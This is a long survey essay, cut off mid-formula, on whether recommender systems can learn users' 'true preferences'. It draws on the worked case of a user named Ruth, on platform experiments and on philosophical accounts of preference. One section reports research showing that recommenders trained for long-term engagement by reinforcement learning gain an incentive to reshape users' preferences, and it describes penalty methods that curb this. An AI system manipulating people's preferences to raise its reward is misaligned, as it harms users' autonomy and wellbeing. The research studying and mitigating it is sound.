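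Suppose Ruth would have given a film three stars, but the site displays a prediction of five, which pulls her rating a quarter of the way up, to three and a half. The recorded error is 1.5 stars instead of 2, so the site looks more accurate than it is. The site then learns from the inflated rating. The prediction may not have changed how much Ruth likes the film. She may just be unsure how many stars to give it and take the prediction as a hint.

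If exposure does change her liking, the app's guess about what she prefers can become true because the app acts on it. Suppose Ruth likes gossip and jazz equally, at 5 out of 10, and each exposure closes 2 percent of the gap between her liking and 10. She happens to click on a gossip clip, so the app estimates her liking for gossip at 5.1 and shows her nothing else. After twenty clips, her liking for gossip has reached 6.7, and she now prefers it to jazz. If she had clicked on jazz instead, the app would have shown her jazz, and she would have come to prefer that. Either way, engineers who checked the app's predictions against her behaviour would find them accurate.

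Ruth's case differs from the loop Farah was caught in, where her feed filled with conservative posts because of where she lived. Farah's interests had stayed the same and her clicks misrepresented them, whereas Ruth's clicks reflect a preference she now has. Better inference could in principle correct Farah's profile, but Ruth's no longer contains an error.

### Accurate recommendations that bore people

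In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight describes a mathematical model of what happens when engagement-driven recommendations shape people's tastes. People in the model enjoy an unfamiliar style more as they get to know it, until they hear it too often and get bored. A platform that measures only engagement can't tell a bad song from one that listeners haven't had time to appreciate.

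Suppose Ruth gets 5 units of enjoyment each time she plays familiar pop. Her first jazz track gives her 2, and each later one gives her 1 more than the one before, up to 8.

| Plays | Total enjoyment from pop | Total enjoyment from jazz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 12 | 60 | 75 |

A test that ends after three plays favours pop, even if the platform predicts her response to each track perfectly. Knight argues that this happens on real platforms because their tests usually run for weeks or months, while people take years to develop a taste for a genre. His example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. An algorithm that tested it on disco and funk fans in 1978 would have correctly predicted low engagement and stopped promoting it.

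In Knight's model, a platform can also fail because it treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignores the effect of its own earlier recommendations. It then reaches a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are accurate as long as it doesn't change its behavior. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a version that Knight calls straddling. The platform plays a very good item until the listener is sick of it, then switches to a mediocre one just long enough to confirm that it is mediocre. It never rests the good item long enough for her to enjoy it again.

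Knight ran 1,000 trials of the model. Moderate errors in prediction made simulated listeners better off in the long run, because they got a break from their favourites and heard unfamiliar styles. Larger errors made them worse off. Platforms don't need to aim for inaccuracy, because they can introduce variety deliberately, as Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*. Knight also recommends more exploration. Spotify reports that a new system for recommending podcasts increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 percent in tests with millions of users. Those tests didn't measure boredom, and nobody has yet tracked real listeners for long enough to test Knight's model.

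A system that learns how Ruth's tastes develop and plans years ahead can also plan to change them. A supporter of better inference could accept the earlier points and still propose such a system, and Knight also recommends longer horizons.

### Why it can pay to change users

Suppose the last table showed gossip instead of jazz, and minutes watched instead of enjoyment. Ruth would watch gossip for only 2 minutes at first, but for 8 after a week. A system that maximises total viewing over twelve plays would choose gossip, for the same reason that a music service maximising enjoyment over the same period would choose jazz. The calculation is the same whether the system is helping Ruth acquire a taste she is glad of or making her easier to keep on the app.

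Platforms increasingly train recommenders for long-term engagement by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns through trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. Carroll and colleagues explain why such a system has an incentive to shift users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them, strong preferences can produce more engagement than mild ones, and predictable people are easier to serve. A system scored only on engagement would do well even if it completely overwrote Ruth's preferences, as long as she kept watching. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any representation of manipulation.

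Engineers can remove the incentive by training the system to consider only Ruth's next response. This myopic system is not rewarded for engagement that a change in her tastes would bring later. But it still shows her what she is most likely to watch now, and repeated exposure can change what she likes.

### Penalising departures from a safe baseline

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate such shifts before they release a new recommender. They train a neural network on records of the items that earlier recommenders showed and the items that users chose. The network learns to infer each user's current preferences from this history, as a vector like Ruth's. It links preferences to choices with a rule similar to the one for random mistakes described earlier, in which people are more likely to choose items they like more, but don't always do so. To simulate the new recommender,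 designers generate the items it would show, use the network to predict what the user would choose, add that choice to her history and repeat.

The designers also need to judge whether the resulting shift is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues choose some changes that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from those as a reason for concern, without trying to define good and bad changes. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural preference shifts" that would occur if she saw random items.

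They then train the recommender to show items that would be engaging under the preferences it has induced, the initial preferences and the natural ones. Suppose Ruth's profile has moved from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.8), where the first number stands for practical instruction and the second for gossip. Under a random feed, it would have moved to (0.8, 0.4). The scores below are dot products of these profiles with the vectors from the first section, (1.0, 0.1) for the bread lesson and (0.1, 1.2) for the gossip clip.

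| | Bread lesson | Gossip clip |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 0.58 | **1.01** |
| Initial preferences | **0.94** | 0.57 |
| Preferences under a random feed | **0.84** | 0.56 |
| Total | **2.36** | 2.14 |

A recommender that considered only Ruth's current preferences would show her gossip. With the other two included, it shows her the bread lesson.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because researchers can't directly observe real users' preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were more convenient given the content they expected to see. Four recommenders produced the following average scores over 1,000 simulated histories.

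| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would have slightly disliked before it changed their preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept the long-horizon recommender much closer to both baselines and reduced its engagement by 30 percent, which a company would probably consider a large loss.

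Those results assume exact knowledge of how users' preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders using only what their neural network had learned from past choices. The penalised system still scored much higher, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true figure, but its estimates still put the two systems in the correct order, so a designer could have used them to pick the safer one.

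Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulated world in which a recommender does better by shifting users' preferences, so the results don't show how often real platforms shift them. The method also infers preferences from choices using an assumed rule linking the two. If Ruth watches gossip on impulse, the network may record the impulse as her preference and then protect it from change.

The baselines have problems too. If Ruth's initial preferences are the standard, learning to love jazz counts as harm, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people the same. Ideally, they would compare her with a version of herself who had access to all content and full control over how her preferences developed. A random feed is a practical substitute, but it isn't neutral. If 60 percent of the videos on the app are gossip, a random feed will be 60 percent gossip,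 and watching it will change her too. Creators may also have made so much gossip because earlier recommenders rewarded it. Designers can combine several baselines, as Carroll and colleagues do, but choosing any baseline still requires someone to decide which changes are more acceptable than others.

### What experiments on real people have found

In a simulation, the designers decide how much users' preferences change. Experiments on real people have often found smaller effects, though most measured political attitudes rather than tastes.

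For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, depending on the participant's group.

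The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. People choosing at random would have shown a difference of about 12 points because of what was on offer. So viewing could have changed this much without any change in what people wanted to watch.

The slanted recommendations hardly changed participants' attitudes. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in most groups, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the most conservative position. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people to a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, didn't alter the overall conclusion.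 But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found little sign that YouTube was pushing people towards extremes. Some of their bots copied the first half of a real person's viewing history, then followed only YouTube's recommendations. These bots watched less partisan content than the person did, especially when that person had watched a lot of far-right news. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. Their design separates the recommender's current influence from people's current choices, but it can't show whether years of earlier recommendations helped form the preferences behind those choices.

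An experiment on X found a clearer effect on opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the experiment. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

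Switching from the chronological feed to X's algorithmic feed made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative overall, by 0.12 standard deviations. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities.

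Switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on political attitudes. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had found the same, and many people took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't influence politics. Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, that the algorithm on X had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss effects that began years earlier. However, the people who changed their opinions were from the minority who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users.

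This asymmetry also matters for the idea that users can protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who clicks less whenever she notices that her opinion has moved too far from where it started. Leaving out the influence of friends, suppose each click sets her new opinion to

0.5 × original opinion + 0.2 × current opinion + 0.3 × recommended opinion

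If a user's original opinion is 0 and the app always recommends content at 1, her opinion reaches 0.375 if she clicks constantly. If she then stops clicking, it returns almost to 0 within three steps. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh build this return into their model as an assumption, citing evidence that people tend to go back to a baseline. On X, people did not go back after seven weeks without the algorithm, perhaps because they still saw posts from the accounts they had followed. A user would also have to notice that her opinion had changed, which is difficult if the new one seems as much her own as the old one did.

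The kind of content may matter more than its political direction. Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X, in which moving posts hostile to the other party up or down people's feeds changed how they felt about that party. An outside expert said in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often has little effect, but targeting animosity has a measurable one. The expert warned that the experiment took place at the height of an election campaign and measured only short-term effects.

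In the largest recent experiment, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) measured how the behaviour of 8.5 million Netflix users changed when the company improved its recommendations. People watched more, relied on recommendations more, and shifted their viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Viewing figures alone can't show whether their tastes broadened or they had always liked such titles and only now found them.

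Researchers could test whether a recommender had changed people's preferences by giving two similar groups different feeds for several months, then offering both groups the same choices and comparing what they chose and how much they enjoyed it. A lasting difference would be hard to explain by the options available. None of these experiments ran this test for tastes in videos, music or films. The closest evidence comes from the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which paid people to cut back on social media and found that they kept using it less for weeks after the payments stopped. That experiment changed how long people spent on the apps but did not change what the apps recommended.

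## What a "true preference" could be

Suppose Ruth watches an hour of gossip every night but says she wants to watch documentaries. She has seen only a few documentaries, and she might judge differently if she learned, for example, that many of the ones on her app are inaccurate, or that gossip gives her most of what she talks about with her sister. The hopeful argument assumes that there is already a fact about which she truly prefers before the app tries to measure it. Philosophers and economists disagree about what kind of fact this could be. Their accounts lead to different feeds, and on some accounts there may be no true preference for the app to find.

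### What she chooses

If preferences are simply what choices reveal, Ruth prefers gossip because she picks it over available documentaries, and the app should show her gossip. The app needs only a record of what she chose and what else was available. An observer can check that record, and nobody overrules Ruth by claiming to know better.

But choices also depend on things that seem unrelated to what people want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. Some chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for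 delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

Suppose Ruth watches whichever video the app puts first. Her choices then reveal that she prefers gossip to documentaries and also documentaries to gossip. A revealed-preference theorist can remove the contradiction by counting "gossip at the top" and "gossip further down" as different options. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that decision theory can't settle which options count as the same. Separating the options this way makes Ruth's choices consistent, but it doesn't help the app decide what to put at the top.

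Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious rule. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when A is available. Suppose the app offers Ruth the same three videos on two occasions.

| Occasion | On offer | Ruth picks |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight, to watch now | Gossip, documentary, football | Gossip |
| Breakfast, to watch that evening | Gossip, documentary, football | Documentary |

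Ruth has sometimes picked gossip when a documentary was available, and sometimes the reverse, so neither is better by this rule. Both are better than football, which she never picks. The app can drop football, but the rule doesn't determine which of the other two to show her. Because Bernheim and Rangel's rule never overrules a person's choices, it often leaves options unranked.

### What she would choose without mistakes

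One way to get an answer is to discard choices a person made in poor conditions. Infante and colleagues explain that Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice as suspect if the conditions impaired someone's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. If tiredness has this effect on Ruth at midnight, the app should ignore her midnight choice and show her documentaries. If she was rushing at breakfast and barely read the titles, it should ignore her breakfast choice and show her gossip. The app therefore needs evidence about how she chooses as well as what she chooses. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents this approach's lack of unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives as an advantage.

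The economist John Harsanyi was willing to make larger corrections. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he separates a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Under a principle he calls preference autonomy, only a person's own wants can ultimately determine what is good or bad for her. He thinks the claim that gossip is bad for Ruth, for example, makes sense only if it means that gossip conflicts with her own deeper preferences.

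The simplest cases involve a factual error. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work against it. Ron would ask for a different medicine if he knew the medical facts, so his informed preference is for that one. Harsanyi applies the same idea to addiction. Suppose an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious, perhaps by seeking medical help. His informed preference is then to quit, even if he keeps taking it. If he carefully reaches the opposite conclusion, his informed preference is to continue.

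By this test, the app should show Ruth documentaries if she has thought about her evenings and acted on her conclusion, for example by setting a time limit on gossip. But Harsanyi also describes "spurious" preferences, including ones that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated, and Ruth's wish for documentaries could be one of these. He accepts that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so the app would have to estimate what she would want if she were informed, which she may never have been.

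Infante and colleagues call this kind of correction "preference purification." They argue that it assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a shell of ordinary psychology that distorts what the agent does. Economists who correct people's choices need the corrected preferences to be consistent, but don't explain what kind of reasoning would produce them.

Infante and colleagues test the idea with Joe, who buys cream cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but those facts may still not settle which item is better for him overall. If they don't, he can take whichever one catches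 his eye without making an error in reasoning. Joe's sensitivity to the display therefore doesn't prove that he is making a mistake or that he has a consistent underlying preference.

A perfectly rational Ruth might likewise know everything about gossip and documentaries and still not rank one above the other. This possibility is also a problem for the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, which gives the reflective self definite values. Infante and colleagues doubt that the reflective part of the mind can supply such values. It evolved later than the automatic part and may mainly help with difficult problems, which it could do without a complete set of preferences of its own.

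The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that one can correct Joe's preferences without assuming an inner agent. In his version, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, which is good evidence that he would rather eat fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regret depends on where he is. In front of a mirror, with no appetite, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, hungry and without enough money for cake, he might equally regret having to eat fruit. Asking him which moment shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is. Similarly, when Ruth is at breakfast she might regret the gossip, then at midnight resent the app for replacing it with a film about glaciers.

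A defender can also drop the hidden reasoner and define Ruth's corrected preferences as those she would have if her aims, beliefs and choices were made coherent with as few changes as possible. If she intends to learn something every evening but watches gossip that she knows teaches her nothing, she could resolve the conflict either by watching documentaries or by giving up the intention, and it isn't obvious which is the smaller change.

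The objection is convincing against the idea that every inconsistent choice hides a consistent preference, but people still make plenty of ordinary mistakes. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that someone comparing complicated tariffs for the same energy would rather pay less. If Ruth opens a "documentary" that turns out to be an advertisement for vitamins, the app can treat that click as a mistake without any theory of rational agency.

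### What she wants to want

Frankfurt's work on second-order desires offers a different reason to favour the documentaries. For him, the important kind is the second-order volition, a person's wish that a particular desire move them to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to act on a different desire. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College teaching notes, Frankfurt writes that such an addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". If Ruth feels this way about gossip, the app should help her by showing documentaries.

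She may not feel this way. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton", and Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that a wanton can have conflicting desires but doesn't care which prevails. If Ruth likes both kinds of video and doesn't care which desire wins, she has no second-order volitions about her viewing to guide the app. To find out, the app would have to ask about her desires as well as her opinion of videos. It could ask whether she would like to be less interested in gossip, and then check whether she welcomes help with that.

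But the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt had not explained why a second-order desire, which is still only a desire, should have special authority. Ruth may want to want documentaries and also wish she were less of a snob about gossip. If her second-order desire outranks her craving, this third-order desire seems to outrank both, and a fourth-order desire could outrank all three.

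Frankfurt replied that people can stop without being arbitrary. Someone who has checked a sum and is confident of the answer can stop checking, because she expects further checks to agree. Likewise, if Ruth wholeheartedly commits herself to documentaries, she has no reason to keep asking whether she wants to want them. This explains why she can stop asking, but it is a weaker reason for the app to favor her commitment, since people can also be wholehearted about ideals they absorbed from their parents without much thought.

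In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) give second-order preferences, or preferences about one's preferences, an important role, but say a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ruth mildly wishes she liked documentaries but gets great pleasure from gossip, the app might still show her gossip. Someone would have to decide how much weight each desire deserves.

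### What she would want if she knew more

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

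This differs slightly from Harsanyi's account, in which Ruth's true preferences are those she herself would have if she knew the facts. A fully informed Ruth would already know the content of every documentary on the app and might find them all tedious. She could still recommend them to the actual Ruth, who knows much less. Railton's version relies on what the informed Ruth would recommend, so it doesn't attribute her tastes to the actual Ruth.

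What the app should show Ruth then depends on facts about the videos and her life. The informed Ruth would probably recommend the documentaries if they are good and would satisfy Ruth's curiosity, but she might recommend gossip if the documentaries are full of errors and gossip helps Ruth stay close to her sister. The app could gather evidence by giving Ruth accurate descriptions and a few weeks with each kind of video, or by asking people with similar aims who know both kinds well.

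David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information needed to compare whole lives. Knowing what a life is like seems to require living it, and some lives can't be experienced in the same way after living others. Someone who has already sampled every modern way of life can't experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else does. Living the lives one after another doesn't solve this, because each would change how the person experienced the next. On a smaller scale, a critic who has seen ten thousand documentaries may no longer know what it is like to be gripped by a first one.

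Connie Rosati added in 1995 that absorbing so much information might change the advisor's personality and concerns to the point where it is unclear why her wishes should have authority over Ruth.

A defender of Railton can answer that the informed Ruth starts with Ruth's own motives and gains only knowledge. Ruth also needs far less than full information to choose what to watch one evening, since she can learn that a documentary contains invented interviews without living every possible life. This reply works well for small choices, but it is less convincing when a feed affects whether she takes up a religion or changes career, because learning more could then change what she cares about.

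Even for small choices, someone has to specify the ideal conditions. Franklin and colleagues point out that requirements such as full information, calm reflection and plenty of time are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that preferences alone can't determine what counts as "full information". Ruth might lose interest in gossip if she met a singer whose life it had made miserable. A designer would have to decide whether that meeting gives her a relevant fact or just makes her feel guilty.

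### Preferences that form when someone asks

All these accounts allow for errors in measuring Ruth's preference. Research on gambling suggests that she may sometimes have no preference until someone asks. In 1973 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where people played for chips. One pair of gambles was the following.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
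|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Gamble B | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Asked to choose between A and B, people picked each about equally often. Asked to name a selling price for each, they priced B higher about 88 percent of the time. Of the people who had chosen A, 87 percent priced B higher. In an earlier laboratory experiment, published in 1971, 73 percent of 173 participants priced the other gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

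One explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning. Infante and colleagues use such reversals against Hausman's suggestion that researchers could find people's real preferences by presenting options without bias. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of bets they give systematically different answers. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

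Ruth's case could work the same way. A gossip clip is almost certain to amuse her a little, while a documentary has a small chance of being wonderful. She might tap the gossip when shown both thumbnails, yet say she would pay more to keep documentaries on the app. If she constructs both answers on the spot, the app would have no basis for treating one as her true preference and the other as a distortion of it.

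The app still has to show her something. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler discuss a similar problem in the cafeteria example that Infante and colleagues borrowed for Joe. The director has to put some food at the front, and customers tend to take what is there. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that if the arrangement significantly affects what customers choose, their true preferences "do not formally exist", so the director should choose the arrangement she thinks is best for them. But in *Nudge* (2008) they say they want to make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues reply that those judgements may depend on the arrangement too.

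If Ruth's preference doesn't exist yet, the app can at most give her good conditions for forming one. It could let her sample both kinds of video, vary their order and allow her time to decide. Designers would need a standard for good conditions, and they couldn't base it on her preference, because the conditions are meant to produce that preference.

The threat has limits. Reversals are most likely when options are close in overall value but have different strengths, and hardly anyone would price a gamble that always loses above one that always wins. Ruth will probably reject football however the app asks. Chen and colleagues found that MovieLens members who rated a film twice were fairly consistent, which also suggests that people don't make up every answer from nothing. However, the members used the same star scale both times, so they could have constructed similar answers twice. A better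 test would measure preferences in several ways. If Ruth prefers documentaries whether she chooses, rates, pays or plans ahead, it's much less likely that she made up the preference for the occasion.

Brown accepts that people construct some of their desires but thinks self-knowledge still matters. He imagines a frustrated lawyer who realises she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. In a sense, the conversation created her desire. But whether painting would suit her depends partly on her temperament and the challenges she enjoys, and she can be right or wrong about those. Even if Ruth has no settled preference for documentaries, there may be a fact about whether she finds learning satisfying.

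### Preferences that adapt to poor options

Suppose instead that Ruth used to want documentaries, but her app had hardly any good ones in her language. After a year of searching she gave up, and now she says she never cared for them. She chooses gossip, says she prefers it, and wants to want it.

The philosopher Jon Elster compared such changes to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what is available. He distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit their circumstances. If Ruth is like the fox, her present satisfaction is poor evidence that the app serves her well. The app should offer her good documentaries again and see whether her old interest returns. It can't recognise the problem from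 her current clicks, so it would need to know what options she had when her taste changed.

Donald Bruckner defended many of these preferences in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). It is often sensible for people to adjust their wants to what they can have. A runner with a damaged knee may come to love swimming, and it would be strange to dismiss her enjoyment just because she would still be running if she could. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. If Ruth understands how she came to like gossip and is happy about it, the app should treat that preference like any other.

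But her endorsement may also have adapted. After years of poor documentaries, she might think carefully about them and still underestimate how good they can be. Bruckner's defender can ask her to reflect with better information, but this again raises the question of how much is enough.

Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn, who argued in 2011 that hidden influences on preferences are wrong because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this view, how a preference changed matters, as well as which options were available. Ruth knows why she changed if she decided to stop wanting documentaries because she couldn't find any, but she probably doesn't if a ranking formula hid them without her knowing because they lowered her viewing time.

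### From preference to welfare

Recommender researchers seldom say which of these accounts they mean. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field lacks a coherent theory of welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, because researchers are confused about how choice relates to preference and how preference relates to welfare. They say researchers support both links with economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. They doubt that recommenders have any genuine information about the relevant preferences, and they call for an interdisciplinary research programme to develop better foundations.

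Both links can fail, because Ruth may choose gossip without preferring it in any of the more demanding senses, and she may prefer something that doesn't make her life better. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman, who defends correcting mistaken preferences, denies that satisfying even informed and rational preferences is the same as being well off. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of welfare, because people tend to choose with reasonable beliefs about what will benefit them. On his view, Ruth's choices give the app useful but imperfect evidence of what is good for her.

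Some recent work focuses on welfare but leaves the first link largely unchanged. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, design a system that suggests places to go. It subtracts the cost of travel from the benefit of the visit, and under one of their rules it makes a suggestion only if the user is sufficiently likely to benefit overall. If a restaurant across town is worth 8 to Ruth and the trip costs her 9, the system should either suggest nothing or suggest a nearby café worth 5 that costs 1 to reach.

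Taking the journey into account improves on ranking by popularity. But Uğurel and Yabe define the benefit as the dot product of the user's preference vector and the features of the place, the same calculation a video app uses to predict how much Ruth will like a video. They tested the idea on simulated travellers, whose true preferences they knew because they had assigned them. With real people, someone would still have to decide which of their desires the vector should contain.

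Edelman and colleagues want to replace preferences with "thick models of value". A preference ordering records that Ruth ranks documentaries above gossip but not why, so it can't distinguish a lasting value from an addiction, a passing fad or pressure from friends. A thick model would include the reasons behind her ranking and the connections between her values. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant infers that she means vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

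Suppose Ruth wants documentaries because she wants to understand the news and discuss it with her father. An app that used this reason could reject a documentary about sharks, suggest a good long article, and identify a piece of gossip as relevant to a story they have been following. It could also explain each suggestion so that she could correct it. The app couldn't do these things with only a ranking that puts documentaries above gossip.

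Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Ruth's reasons could also be as spurious as her preferences. Edelman and colleagues don't want to impose any one idea of a good life, but their models would restrict what can count as a value. They contrast values such as love and community with signals such as tastes and addictions. If Ruth says that gossip makes her feel part of a community, someone has to decide whether she is describing a value or making an excuse for a habit.

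### What inference could discover

Each account leaves something for the app to learn from data, but only after someone has made a judgement that the data can't supply.

| Account | What evidence could show | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What Ruth picks from a given screen | Whether her picks are what matters, and which screens to use |
| Choice without mistakes | What she picks when alert and well informed | What counts as a mistake |
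| Second-order desire | Which desire she wants to act on | Whether that desire outranks the others |
| Full information | How her view changes as she learns more | Which facts are relevant and how to present them |
| Constructed preference | How her answer varies with the question | Which way of asking is fair |
| Adaptive preference | What options she had when her taste formed | Whether a taste formed that way should count |

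Revealed preference and second-order desire give the clearest facts about what someone prefers. What Ruth would pick from a particular screen is a fact about her behaviour, and her wish to be less interested in gossip, if she has one, is a fact about her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour alone can't establish that she has this wish, but other evidence and reasonable assumptions might. Once designers specify what counts as a mistake or as relevant information, there may also be facts about what she would choose without mistakes or with more knowledge, though some comparisons could remain undecided. If she constructs her preference when asked, there is no earlier preference to find, only facts about how she responds to different questions. If her preference is adaptive, we can discover how it formed, but that doesn't determine whether her present taste should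 count.

The judgements in the last column are partly moral, because they determine whose view of Ruth's interests prevails and when others may overrule her. Harsanyi adds another moral judgement by excluding clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, when adding up what is good for society, even if they are someone's true preferences. If Ruth likes gossip because she enjoys seeing people humiliated, showing that the preference is truly hers would not settle whether the app should satisfy it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that designers can't avoid such decisions by letting a platform's users vote on them, because somebody has to choose what goes to the vote.

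In many cases the choice of account makes no difference. Ruth doesn't pick football, doesn't want to want it and would probably not want it if she knew more, so the app can leave it out under any of the accounts. Better inference can find more cases where the accounts agree. For gossip and documentaries, where they disagree, the app could ask Ruth which account to follow. But her answer may differ between breakfast and midnight, so the designers would have to decide when to ask.

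## Which preferences count when a person changes

Suppose the designers of Ruth's app settle on one account of true preference, and the app's model of what she wants is always accurate by that account. The model also correctly predicts how each video would change what she wants. In January she wants bread lessons and would hate to become a gossip fan. If the app showed her enough gossip, she would be a fan by June and glad of the change. The designers have nothing left to infer about her preferences, but they must still decide whether the app should serve the ones she has in January or the ones she could have by June.

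Personalised AI assistants treat a user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when a system can influence the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Three of them had also worked on penalising departures from a safe baseline.

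### A reward function that can change

In a standard Markov decision process, a system takes actions (a) that lead from one situation (s) to the next, and a single reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state includes anything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. They assume that the designer knows all of this exactly.

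A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

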